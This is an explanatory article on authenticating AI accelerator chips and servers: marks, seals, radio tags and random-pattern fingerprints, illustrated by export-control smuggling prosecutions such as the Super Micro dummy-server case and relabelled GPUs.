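# Anti-counterfeiting marks and tamper-evident authentication for AI chips

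## What it means to authenticate an AI chip

Authenticating an object means confirming that its stated maker did make it. For AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence, the term usually also covers confirming that a particular chip or server is the one on record and that nobody has altered it since the record began. Most of the techniques come from other fields, chiefly brand protection, military parts procurement and hardware security.

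An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI training and use. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many mathematical operations in parallel. Others, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units, suit a narrower range of work. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts Nvidia's share of the market at 80 to 95 percent, excluding Google's chips, which Google rents out but does not sell. It puts Nvidia's 2024 shipments of the H100, then its most advanced model, at 1.5 to 2 million units.

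Governments take an interest in AI chips because they are harder to copy than data, algorithms and trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four other useful properties: outsiders can detect large clusters of chips because they need big data centers that use a lot of power, sellers can refuse to supply a customer, officials can count computing power, and very few firms make the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC fabricates the processor wafers and packages the chips for the leading US designers, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Compute governance means using these properties to steer AI development by tracking or restricting the chips and servers it needs.

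The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five federal prosecutions over alleged attempts to get the equipment there anyway. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty mechanisms for monitoring chips and enforcing rules about them, Ansari (2026) observed that export controls depend on somebody being able to confirm who is using a chip after its sale and notice when it slips through a third country, but provide no means of doing either. Border detectors can pick up fissile material because it is radioactive. GPUs emit nothing comparable, so officials depend on records, markings, electronic identities and visits to account for them.

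### From die to rack

A chip starts as a die, a small rectangle cut from a silicon wafer on which a factory has patterned the circuits. The factory's packaging plant tests the dies, encases the good ones in a protective package and tests them again under extreme temperatures and voltages. In a modern AI accelerator, the package holds processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them. The package goes onto a printed circuit board. One or more boards go into a server, along with general-purpose processors and networking equipment, and the servers go into a rack.

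Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, shows how much hardware each layer contains. Each Rubin GPU has two compute dies (Aubrey, *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*) and eight stacks of memory (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*). Nvidia counts twelve chips per GPU. The next layer up is a board that Nvidia calls a superchip, which joins two GPUs to one central processor and carries 30 chips. Each compute tray, the server in this design, holds two superchips, and 18 trays supply the rack's 72 GPUs. Nvidia says the whole rack holds 1.3 million components and weighs about 4,000 pounds.

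A mark sits on only one of these layers. A serial number on the outside of a server identifies the case, but the GPUs inside may have changed since it was attached. Modular construction makes such changes quicker. Nvidia says a compute tray now takes five minutes to assemble, down from nearly two hours in the previous generation. Rules and products also do not always refer to the same layer. US export controls define restricted chips by their performance, while Nvidia, according to Aubrey, now treats the entire data center as the unit of computing. Anyone checking "a chip" has to decide early which layer the record describes and how that layer connects to the ones above and below it.

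### Six questions about one chip

A check on a chip or server may be after any of six things, and the evidence for each is different.

| Question | Short name | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the unit genuine? | Genuineness | A mark or electronic identity that only the maker could have produced |
| Which unit is it? | Identity | A serial number or fingerprint that matches a single entry in a record |
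| Has anyone altered it? | Integrity | Seals, physical examination, a signed report of the firmware it is running |
| Where is it? | Location | A visit, or the time a signal takes to travel between the chip and known servers |
| Who controls it? | Control | Ownership papers and cloud providers' records of their customers |
| What is it doing? | Use | Logs, power readings, analysis of the computing workload |

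Researchers also treat these separately. Ansari lists chip registries, location tracking, customer identity checks, workload classification and physical inspection as separate entries and rates the readiness of each. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying a chip's location, verifying its workload and designing anti-tamper hardware as three distinct unsolved problems.

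Marks and seals can help establish only a chip's genuineness, identity and integrity. An ink or chemical tag travels with the GPU, so it reads the same in Texas as in Shanghai, and it doesn't change when the owner sells the server, leases it or rents it out over the internet. An unbroken seal is evidence that nobody has opened the case, but the software inside can change completely without anyone touching the hardware. Verifying location requires other techniques, such as the timed signals that are the subject of the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025.

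Many marks do not even cover all of the first three rows of the table. *Anti-counterfeiting and anti-piracy technology guide*, from the European Union's intellectual property office (EUIPO), describes chemical and physical markers as tools that authenticate goods without uniquely identifying them. A laboratory that finds the right substance on a chip has evidence that the chip came from the right maker, but cannot tell it from the thousands of others that carry the same substance. EUIPO says inks and printed patterns also serve mainly to authenticate, while electronic devices such as radio tags can identify, authenticate and track individual goods. Tracking here means a series of scans, each of which places the tag near a particular reader at a particular moment. The record doesn't cover the time between scans.

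### Counterfeits, new labels, dummies and diverted goods

Four kinds of deception recur in this field, and each attacks a different part of the table.

Counterfeiting is passing an object off as a product it is not. *Subpart 202.1* of the US defense procurement rules defines a counterfeit electronic part as an unauthorized reproduction, substitution or alteration that someone has knowingly misrepresented as an authentic, unmodified part from the original manufacturer. This covers more than copying a design, which for a leading AI chip would require one of the world's most advanced factories. A more practical counterfeit is a worn GPU sold as new, or a lower-grade chip sold as a better one. The word "genuine" needs care because the lower-grade chip may contain real Nvidia silicon and still be counterfeit.

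Relabelling is changing the markings on hardware, genuine or not, so that it appears to be something else. Counterfeiters do it to make poor goods look valuable, but smugglers can use it to disguise valuable ones. *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, from the U.S. Department of Justice, summarizes a criminal complaint alleging that workers in US warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with ones bearing the name of a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN". According to the department, the export paperwork allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. An officer who reads only the label would misidentify such a unit and have no reason to look for it on any list of controlled hardware.

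Substitution means putting a dummy, a non-working replica, where a real server should be. Prosecutors accuse three people connected with the server maker Super Micro of using fake equipment to mislead an American inspector, as Choudhury reported in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026). A dummy misleads an inspector about location, because the inspector counts the cases and concludes that the exported servers are in the room. This works only if the inspector has not checked the units' genuineness or identity.

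Diversion is sending genuine hardware to a place or user the rules do not allow. Gigabyte, which builds servers with Nvidia processors, said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had been shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian customs seized AI chips worth that amount in 30 servers and suspects a smuggling network of using the country as a transit hub. Diverted hardware fails on the questions of location and control. Diversion is the hardest of the four problems to detect with a mark, because a diverted server can be genuine, correctly labelled and unopened. The mark helps only after someone finds the server in the wrong place and wants to trace its origin.

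### What an inspector can see

Marks are classed as overt, semi-covert or covert according to the equipment needed to read them. The fullest legal definitions come from tobacco regulation, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/576* (2017). An overt mark is one that a person can perceive unaided, such as a hologram or an ink that changes color with the viewing angle. A semi-covert mark needs no training to read, only a simple device such as an ultraviolet torch, a polarizing filter or a magnifier for microprint. A covert mark needs purpose-built tools or a laboratory. Covert marks range from magnetic elements that a special reader detects at a distance to taggants, which are substances added to a product so that a reader or laboratory can recognize it later. For someone planning an inspection, whether a covert mark needs a reader or a laboratory matters as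 much as whether the mark is covert, because a reader can give a result on the spot, while a laboratory needs the sample sent to it.

The regulation obliges EU member states to require that the security feature on every packet contain at least five types of element, including at least one overt, one semi-covert and one covert. The combination makes sense because anyone can check an overt mark, including a forger who wants to copy it, while a covert mark hides more from forgers but also from most honest buyers.

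Seals and enclosures are also classified by how they behave when someone tries to open or alter them. A tamper-evident object is built so that opening or altering it leaves traces an inspector can find. A numbered seal across the lid of a server is a simple example. A tamper-resistant object is built to be difficult to open or alter. A tamper-responsive object reacts to tampering, for example by erasing its cryptographic keys. Ansari describes a proposed tamper-responsive design called FlexHEG, in which a supervising processor shares a protective enclosure with the AI chip. If sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody has yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack.

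One device can combine all three properties, but they suit different circumstances. Evidence of tampering is useful only if an inspector checks for it. A device that responds to tampering doesn't need an inspector present, but a false alarm may ruin an honest owner's hardware.

The protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, which would mostly attack firmware and software; well-funded non-state groups, which could manage some physical attacks; and states, whose laboratories can probe or edit individual chips but are unlikely to do so to thousands. For firms and non-state groups, protection must make cheating cost more than complying. For states, Ansari argues for tamper evidence modeled on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where a country might succeed in attacking its own chips but would leave signs that inspectors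 could find later. That seems a reasonable standard for hardware already in the field, but it does little against the state threat Ansari considers more serious, a backdoor inserted during design, fabrication or packaging. Every chip in the production run would carry the backdoor from the start, so each would still match its record.

### Who does the checking

The manufacturer can recognize its own chips better than anyone because it has the design files and test results and, in the H100, fuses cryptographic keys into the GPU during production. But it may not see a chip again after the sale, and it has a conflict of interest because it earns money from selling more chips. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) described Nvidia responding to investigations with stricter checks. Three months later, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is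 getting worse* (Dent, 2026) said that US officials had reportedly found gaps in the company's due diligence. The EU's tobacco rules address the same conflict of interest by requiring an independent provider to supply at least one element of the mark. A provider can show financial independence by having earned less than 10 percent of its turnover from the tobacco sector over the two years before it takes on the role.

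A buyer can open a chip, run it, or destroy one unit from a batch in testing, but usually has neither a known-good sample for comparison nor the maker's confidential list of features to look for. The buyer therefore trusts the maker or the seller. US defense rules include a category for suppliers that have no contract with the original manufacturer but that a contractor has identified as trustworthy. All this assumes that the buyer wants the truth, but a buyer who is party to a diversion will certify whatever the paperwork requires.

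An export-control officer has legal power over the exporter, but the goods are abroad by the time doubts arise. The usual tool is post-shipment verification, in which officials visit the site to confirm that the goods are at the location and with the recipient the exporter declared. The officer can generally rely on the manufacturer's records, but the site visit is less reliable because the people showing the officer around may be the ones under suspicion.

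A treaty inspector has the least to rely on. The inspected party is a state with state-level laboratories, and the chip's maker may be based in a rival state, so the inspector's own side may doubt the maker's records too. The inspector has only the access that the treaty grants. Ansari notes that even the IAEA works by consent, and that on-site inspection is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The host state, in turn, has reason to fear that the inspector's instruments will pick up commercial or military secrets.

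### The order of the work

Authentication has the same steps for all four kinds of checker, though few of them carry out every step themselves. The first step is enrolment at the factory, where the manufacturer takes a reading from the new unit, such as an electronic key or a physical fingerprint, for comparison with all later readings. Marking adds any identifying feature the unit lacks, and each added mark then needs its own reading.

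The next step is binding, which ties the mark to the unit and each layer of hardware to the next, such as a GPU to its board and the board to its server. The tobacco rules require member states to ensure that marks are protected from replacement, reuse or modification when they are applied, and AI chip marks need the same protection. If a label can be peeled off whole, a match shows only that the label is genuine. The results then go into a record, which in most proposals for AI chips is a registry of individual chips, their owners and their declared locations.

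Inspection may follow months or years later. An inspector reads the marks, examines the seals and compares both with the record, for every unit or for a sample. This takes the right equipment and something to compare against, so the tobacco rules require member states to have the means to analyze every combination of marks they permit, and require manufacturers to provide reference samples on request.

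The last step is to interpret the result. A match supports only the claim that the inspected unit is the enrolled one and shows no alteration that this method could detect on that day. A mismatch may indicate fraud, but it may also occur because a technician replaced a faulty tray without updating the record.

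## How inspectors and buyers have been deceived

Most public evidence about failed checks on AI hardware comes from US smuggling prosecutions. It is detailed but one-sided, since much of it consists of charges that the defendants deny or have not yet answered. It also covers only schemes that were eventually caught. The cases are still useful for designing checks because they show what the accused expected an inspector to look at.

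### The Super Micro warehouses

The fullest account concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia GPUs. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people associated with the company, which is not itself a defendant. The defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The main public source, a press release that the US Department of Justice titled *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, cautions readers to treat every fact in the indictment as an allegation.

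Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in court papers, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. New US export restrictions were due to start on May 13. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw had texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

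The defendants first had to get past Super Micro's own compliance team, which put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to the summary of the indictment in NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. The team relied on documents to confirm that Company-1 was the real user and had somewhere to run the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1 supplied false records to show that Company-1 was the user and helped produce false data-center leases. For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff.

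A separate review by Super Micro's board also found nothing. The company's outside auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned in October 2024, saying it could no longer rely on management, and the board appointed a committee of one director to investigate. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*, reports that the committee examined 11 export transactions and saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. When the company described the review to investors, it addressed sales to Russia but did not mention China. The committee could have been right about all 11 transactions and still missed what was happening with one customer.

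The compliance team's second audit, in August 2025, was supposed to be more rigorous. By then, prosecutors allege, the real servers had gone to China, and the defendants had filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of dummies. Sun allegedly planned an operation of about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the audit, according to the indictment, a Super Micro compliance employee was off site "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense.

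The audit counted 2,107 objects that looked like servers, though accounts differ slightly on who supplied the number. Gerut reports that Sun texted Liaw to say the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders days later. EconoTimes attributes the count to the compliance team.

The auditors checked quantity, location and outward appearance. They assumed that a case of the right shape in a Super Micro box was a working server, and that the people arranging access to the warehouses had no stake in the result. A non-working replica would fail any test that involved switching it on, so if all the real servers were gone, testing a single unit would have exposed the display. But boxed servers in a warehouse have no power or network connection, and an auditor counting boxes has no particular reason to ask for either.

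The next check came in December 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification. Prosecutors allege that some of the same dummies were displayed again in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them. The stickers went on both the dummies and the boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, which EconoTimes dates to December 18, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael", from Company-1's law firm, and answered questions.

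This suggests that the accused expected the officer to compare the numbers on the stickers with a list. That comparison is reliable only if each sticker is still on the unit it was made for. The Justice Department's release describes an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the officer believed the display.

The evidence in the release consists of the camera footage, photographs of the dummies and messages from encrypted apps. The release mentions no serial number, seal or component that gave the replicas away. As far as the department has described the case, a record of people preparing for the inspection exposed the fraud, and the hardware checks contributed little.

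### What Willy Sun admitted

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report based on a court filing. He pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged each defendant with only the first three.

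Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* cited Bloomberg in reporting that Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors. The agreement's cooperation terms were undisclosed at the time, but EconoTimes later reported that it requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. EconoTimes dates the agreement to November 12, which is hard to reconcile with a plea entered under it five weeks earlier. The October date is safer to use for the plea. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027.

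By pleading guilty, Sun admitted joining the conspiracies, but a guilty plea does not necessarily confirm every episode in an indictment. AsiaOne attributes the dummy servers and the false statements to the indictment, and Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, attributes the dummies and the hair dryer to it. Neither reports that Sun described these things in court, so the details most relevant to an inspector, such as the number of dummies and what happened during the audit, remain allegations. The moving of the stickers is the best supported of these because there is video of it.

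The plea also does not decide the case against the other two. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro's chief executive has told investors that the company was a victim of the scheme, and the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of it.

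### SANDKYAN

In the Super Micro case, labels allegedly made worthless objects look like servers. Prosecutors in a Houston case allege that labels disguised valuable GPUs as nondescript goods.

In one part of the Houston investigation, Click2Houston (2025) reported that Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Texas shell company called HAO Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme involving more than $160 million worth of advanced chips. Prosecutors called his the first conviction in an AI technology smuggling case. According to Covering Katy, Hsu traveled to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect the chips he was buying, then sent shipping paperwork that falsely described them as "Computer Servers". Anyone relying on the paperwork had only that description. The chips went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong without the required license.

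The claim that warehouse workers replaced Nvidia labels with SANDKYAN ones has a different legal standing because it comes from a criminal complaint, which the US Department of Justice (2025) noted is merely an allegation. Two other men, Yuan and Gong, were in custody when the department announced the case.

A false brand gets past an officer who only compares the carton's label with the export papers. If both describe ordinary computer parts, the officer has no discrepancy to pursue. This check rests on the assumption that the name on a product is its maker's. An officer who looked up the brand would have found no such manufacturer, but would have needed a reason to look up one ordinary-sounding component among many.

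The published accounts are vague about how the labels were discovered. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta on February 24, 2025, but Covering Katy does not connect that shipment with the false brand. The case does not show that border officers can detect relabelling.

### Paperwork with nothing wrong on it

Other cases needed no physical disguise. In a Tampa prosecution that EconoTimes describes, the buyer of record for GPUs allegedly bound for China was Janford Realtor, which according to prosecutors had never completed a real-estate deal. Checking the order would have turned up a named American buyer, so an inspector would also have had to ask why a real-estate firm with no completed deals wanted data-center processors.

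In a Los Angeles case, the papers looked valid when the goods left the United States. The shipments were labeled for Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors said neither destination required a license at the time. An inspector could have opened every box at the port and found genuine Nvidia equipment, as declared. The alleged deception was about where the equipment would go next, which no inspection at the port could have shown.

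Shipping goods through a third country is an old method. Super Micro itself pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. Gerut found in the court records that the goods had passed through a distributor in Dubai six times between 2001 and 2003. The Commerce Department charged the company with, among other things, wrongly stating on its export declarations that it did not need a license. The company paid about $455,000 in fines and penalties to three government departments and set up an export control program. None of its founders faced charges in that case.

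### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, serial numbers did help trace a diverted machine, a Gigabyte server with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bloomberg, working from serial numbers in Chinese documents, reported that the server was installed at a data center in Shanghai. TechSpot reported that Gigabyte checked the numbers against its records and matched them to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

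The identifier was thus an ordinary serial number, the same kind of mark that was allegedly moved with a hair dryer in the Super Micro case. In the warehouse, the people presenting the serial numbers knew that an export officer was coming to read them, whereas reporters found the Shanghai numbers in documents drawn up inside China for other purposes. Days before Bloomberg's story, Reuters had reported that Chinese central bank records listed up to $270 million of AI computing equipment used to secure financing, much of it registered at the same site. A borrower who offers equipment as security has a reason to identify it correctly, because the lender may want to seize it.

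The serial number match also led to a sale in late 2025, well after the United States tightened its export rules in November 2023. In April 2024, Reuters had found restricted Nvidia chips reaching Chinese organizations through local resellers, in servers from Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro, but it could not determine whether the resellers had bought the equipment before the rules were tightened.

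TechSpot reports that two sets of records matched but does not mention anyone examining the rack. In principle, a document can list a machine that is somewhere else. Gigabyte accepted the match but said it did not know how the hardware had reached China, and it did not name the Malaysian customer. Gigabyte's own check, which consisted of asking customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, had failed. About a year passed between the sale and the discovery, and Gigabyte said it had since made further, smaller shipments to the same customer.

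### Fake chips and diverted ones

The diversion cases involve large sums, including $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment and $160 million in Houston. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges in October 2026 against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes. All of these cases concern genuine hardware, and prosecutors do not describe any customer who paid for an AI accelerator and received a fake.

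Smuggling prosecutions are weak evidence that fakes are rare. Export-control investigators look for restricted hardware on its way to a forbidden destination, so they have little interest in a counterfeit that cannot do the work of a restricted chip. A company that bought used GPUs as new would probably complain to the seller or sue, and would not show up in a smuggling case. The prosecutions can establish that diversion happens on a scale of billions of dollars, but not the ratio of counterfeit to diverted chips.

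The closest thing to counterfeit AI hardware in these cases is the dummy server, which was meant to deceive inspectors. A dummy only has to look right during the visit, but a buyer who installs a server that doesn't work will find out the same day. Anyone hoping to cheat a buyer therefore needs hardware that runs, such as a worn or lower-grade GPU, and a test that only checks whether the machine works would not detect the fraud.

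## Marks and tags from brand protection, and whether they suit chips and servers

The serial-number stickers in the Super Micro case allegedly came off under a hair dryer, so a matching number proved little about the hardware it was stuck to. Sellers of branded goods also face forged and reused labels, and they can buy many kinds of marks and tags to counter them. EUIPO's technology guide is a public catalog of these products. According to EUIPO's *About the Anti-counterfeiting and anti-piracy technology guide (ACAPT Guide)*, the office's observatory on intellectual property infringement prepared it from research by the Italian patent office and first published it in 2021. Wiggin, a law firm, counts five families of technology in the guide, four for physical goods (electronic, marking, chemical and physical, and mechanical) and one for digital media.

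EUIPO wrote the guide for businesses of all sizes, and its typical examples are banknotes, bottle caps and clothing. The entries explain how a technology is meant to work and roughly what it costs, but they are not test reports. Judging whether a mark suits a GPU therefore requires some inference from what the mark is made of and what an inspector needs to read it.

### One unit or a whole class

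For chips, the guide's division of marks into families matters less than its distinction between marks that show a product is genuine and marks that identify a single unit. According to EUIPO's *Mechanical Technologies*, labels, engraving and other mechanical technologies provide only simple authentication on their own, but they can identify a unit if the maker adds something such as a unique code.

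A mark shared by every server from one factory may be enough for a buyer worried about fakes, although the factory's older or cheaper servers would pass too. But an officer doing a post-shipment verification needs to know which individual servers are in the room, and a shared mark can't show that.

A mark's family is only a rough guide to whether it identifies individual units. EUIPO's *Chemical & Physical Technologies* gives that family's main purpose as authentication without unique identification, yet the family includes surface fingerprints, which identify individual objects. It is safer to check whether the maker puts the same mark on every unit or a different one on each, and who keeps the record of the differences.

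### Holograms, inks and copy-detection patterns

Holograms and color-shifting inks are hard to copy because they look different from different angles. A hologram's image also changes with the light, and EUIPO's *Security Holograms* states that color printers, scanners and cameras cannot reproduce a hologram. One widely used type, called dot-matrix in EUIPO's *Traditional Holograms*, has an image made of dots a few tens of microns across, each of which diffracts light separately. Color-shifting ink reflects different wavelengths depending on the angle of the incoming light. A copier views the page from one fixed angle, so it captures only one of the colors, according to EUIPO's *OVI and Iridescent Inks*.

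An inspector checks either mark by tilting it and comparing the effect with the genuine version, from memory or from a sample. The check is most likely to go wrong at the comparison. EUIPO notes that authenticating a hologram requires knowing the original, including any changes to its design. An export officer who has never seen a particular server maker's hologram can confirm only that the box has one.

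Copy-detection patterns let inspectors rely on a measurement instead of their memory. Software generates a small, random-looking image, which the maker prints on the product or its label. Printing or scanning an image always loses some detail, and the pattern is designed to maximize that loss. A forger working from a printed original has to scan and reprint it, so the forgery loses more detail. The inspector photographs the pattern with a phone, and an algorithm measures how much information remains compared with the original. EUIPO's *Copy Detection Patterns* adds that makers can insert the pattern into a QR code, so a single scan could both test for copying and read a serial number.

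Infrared-sensitive ink is invisible without a special reader, and EUIPO's *IR-Sensitive Inks (Infrared)* lists hidden barcodes as a common use. Reactive inks run, stain or change color on contact with water-based liquids or solvents, which EUIPO's *Reactive Inks* describes as a clear sign of attempted alteration. EUIPO's *Inks* rates most ink technologies as cheap and fairly easy to apply, but notes that they can identify a product only if the marking includes a unique code.

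These marks make copying harder but do not stop anyone from moving an original mark to another item. If the stickers in the Super Micro warehouse were originals, holograms would not have prevented their reuse.

### Radio tags and electronic seals

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a microchip with an antenna. When a reader queries the tag by radio, the tag sends back its stored data, which usually include a unique code that a computer looks up in a database. EUIPO's *Passive RFID Tags* covers the cheapest kind, which has no battery and draws power from the reader's signal. These tags work within centimeters of the reader at low frequencies and within a few meters at higher ones. Near-field communication (NFC) is a related technology with a range of less than 10 centimeters. According to EUIPO's *Near Field Communication (NFC)*, an NFC reader can communicate with only one tag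 at a time, but many smartphones have a built-in reader.

RFID readers can scan many tags at once, so an auditor with one could count the boxes in a warehouse much faster than by hand. But the reader counts tags, so the total would be a reliable count of servers only if every tag was still on the right machine.

Some tags are much easier to copy than others. EUIPO's *RFID* attributes a tag's security to its communication protocol and to the protection of its stored data, for example by a password or encryption. A tag that sends the same number to every reader offers little more protection than a printed barcode. A tag with a secret key can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. The electronic identities inside AI chips work on the same principle.

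Servers are hard to tag. Their cases are mostly metal, which interferes with radio signals, whereas EUIPO's examples of products that can hold a passive tag are small non-metallic objects and adhesive labels. A tag inside a closed case may be unreadable from outside, and a tag on the outside, like a serial number there, identifies only the case.

An electronic seal combines an RFID device with a mechanical seal. According to EUIPO's *Electronic Seals*, its purpose is to show clearly that someone has opened the container and to identify the container uniquely. It can also store the route and cargo details, monitor itself and set off an alarm when somebody tampers with it. EUIPO says a good seal should be hard to duplicate, impossible to close again once opened, and verifiable by an operator, either by eye or with a device. Shippers mostly use electronic seals on freight containers. For AI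 hardware, a seal would cover the journey from the factory to the customer, who then has to break it to use the goods. In the Super Micro case, the alleged diversion began after delivery to the customer.

The tags cost very little compared with the hardware. EUIPO puts passive RFID tags at a few euro cents and up, and NFC tags at a few dozen cents. *Combating the Counterfeit* (2025), a review by researchers in Jaipur and Pisa, gives higher ranges, up to "some euros" for RFID and "a few euros" for NFC. A server maker would spend most of the money on readers, databases and changes to production. The review is less reliable on electronic seals, because it doesn't distinguish the devices on freight containers from the digital seals that organizations put on documents.

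### Taggants and tracers

EUIPO's *Chemical Encoding and Tracers* describes taggants, or tracers, as nanometer-scale coded particles. Some glow under certain light and others respond to a magnet. A reading device detects the particles, and the result is compared with the maker's code. EUIPO's example is a garment sold as 40 percent cotton. If the manufacturer adds a tracer to the cotton yarn, the device can measure the amount of tracer years later to check the percentage.

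The tracer is hard to copy because a forger has to know it is there, identify it, and obtain or make the same particles. Keeping the tracer secret also limits who can check for it. EUIPO says that laboratories do all the decoding and that immediate verification on site is often impossible.

EUIPO states that tracer particles can go on any type of surface, but it lists only paper, cardboard, plastic, leather, glass, yarn and fabric, and doesn't mention circuit boards or chip packages. The best evidence that taggants can work on electronics is that the US military required DNA taggants on some of its microchips.

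### Engraving, labels and seals

Laser engraving is one of the few technologies in the guide that EUIPO explicitly lists as suitable for electrical components. The laser removes material or discolors the surface to form a logo, text or an identification code. Very closely spaced grooves can also produce colors that change with the viewing angle, as a hologram does. The inspector reads the mark by eye and compares it with a reference or a list of numbers. According to EUIPO's *Laser Engraving*, the major advantage is that the mark is inseparable from the product. This would prevent anyone from peeling it off and reusing it, but not from engraving the same number on something else. EUIPO warns of considerable changes to the production process and quite significant costs.

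Labels are cheaper and quicker to introduce. An ordinary adhesive label carries a printed code, usually a barcode, and EUIPO's *Adhesive Labels* notes that makers can combine it with more advanced features. Ultra-destructible labels are made of very fragile paper or PVC with extremely strong glue, so they break into small pieces when someone tries to remove them. EUIPO's *Ultra-Destructible Labels* describes any attempt at removal as destined to fail, but this may not hold for a label that spends years on a warm server, where the glue could age.

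A mechanical seal has its own identifying number and is visibly damaged if someone opens it. Unlike an electronic seal, it can't record when or where that happened. EUIPO's *Seals* warns that a mechanical seal's security depends largely on the inspector's experience and ability.

### Random patterns, from enrolment to match

A hologram maker produces identical marks from a master, so a forger who obtains or recreates the master can do the same. Random patterns have no master, and they come from a process that nobody can control in detail, so even the maker cannot produce the same pattern twice.

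EUIPO's *Surface Fingerprint & Laser Surface Analysis* describes one way to make such a pattern. The maker coats a layer of nanoparticles with a silicon-based polymer. The layer shrinks as it dries, and the coating wrinkles differently every time. Other processes scatter small patches of ink that look like accidental smudges, or heat a polymer until random bubbles form in it. Scantrust's *Anti-counterfeiting in 2021* calls the bubble technique glue coding. Adrien's *An effective and inexpensive anti-counterfeiting solution* describes O-KEY, a random colored pattern that a University of Copenhagen team developed. The maker can also use the microscopic roughness of the product's own surface instead of adding a pattern.

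Enrolment comes next. EUIPO's *Unique Identifier Marks* describes recording equipment on the production line that photographs each pattern. Software converts the image into a numerical code, called a signature, and stores both in a database. Later, an inspector scans the same spot, and software computes a new signature and compares it with the stored one. The two are rarely identical, because lighting, angle, dirt and scratches affect the reading, so the system calculates how similar they are and accepts the match if the score passes a threshold.

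The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls the technique artefact metrics and has a standard for testing such systems, ISO 22387. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2022) distinguishes verification from identification. In verification, the object carries an identifier such as a barcode, and the system compares the new reading only with the record for that identifier. In identification, the system compares the reading with every record and returns the closest candidates.

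The difference matters greatly for a large registry. At a false match rate of one in a million, two unrelated patterns pass as the same once in a million comparisons. If a dummy carries a copied serial number, the inspector compares its pattern only with the record for that number, so the dummy has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. If the inspector instead searches a registry of N records, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N, assuming the comparisons are independent. For 2 million records, the upper estimate of Nvidia's H100 shipments in 2024, the chance is about 86 percent. A chip registry that depended on searching by pattern would need a far lower false match rate than one that also used serial numbers.

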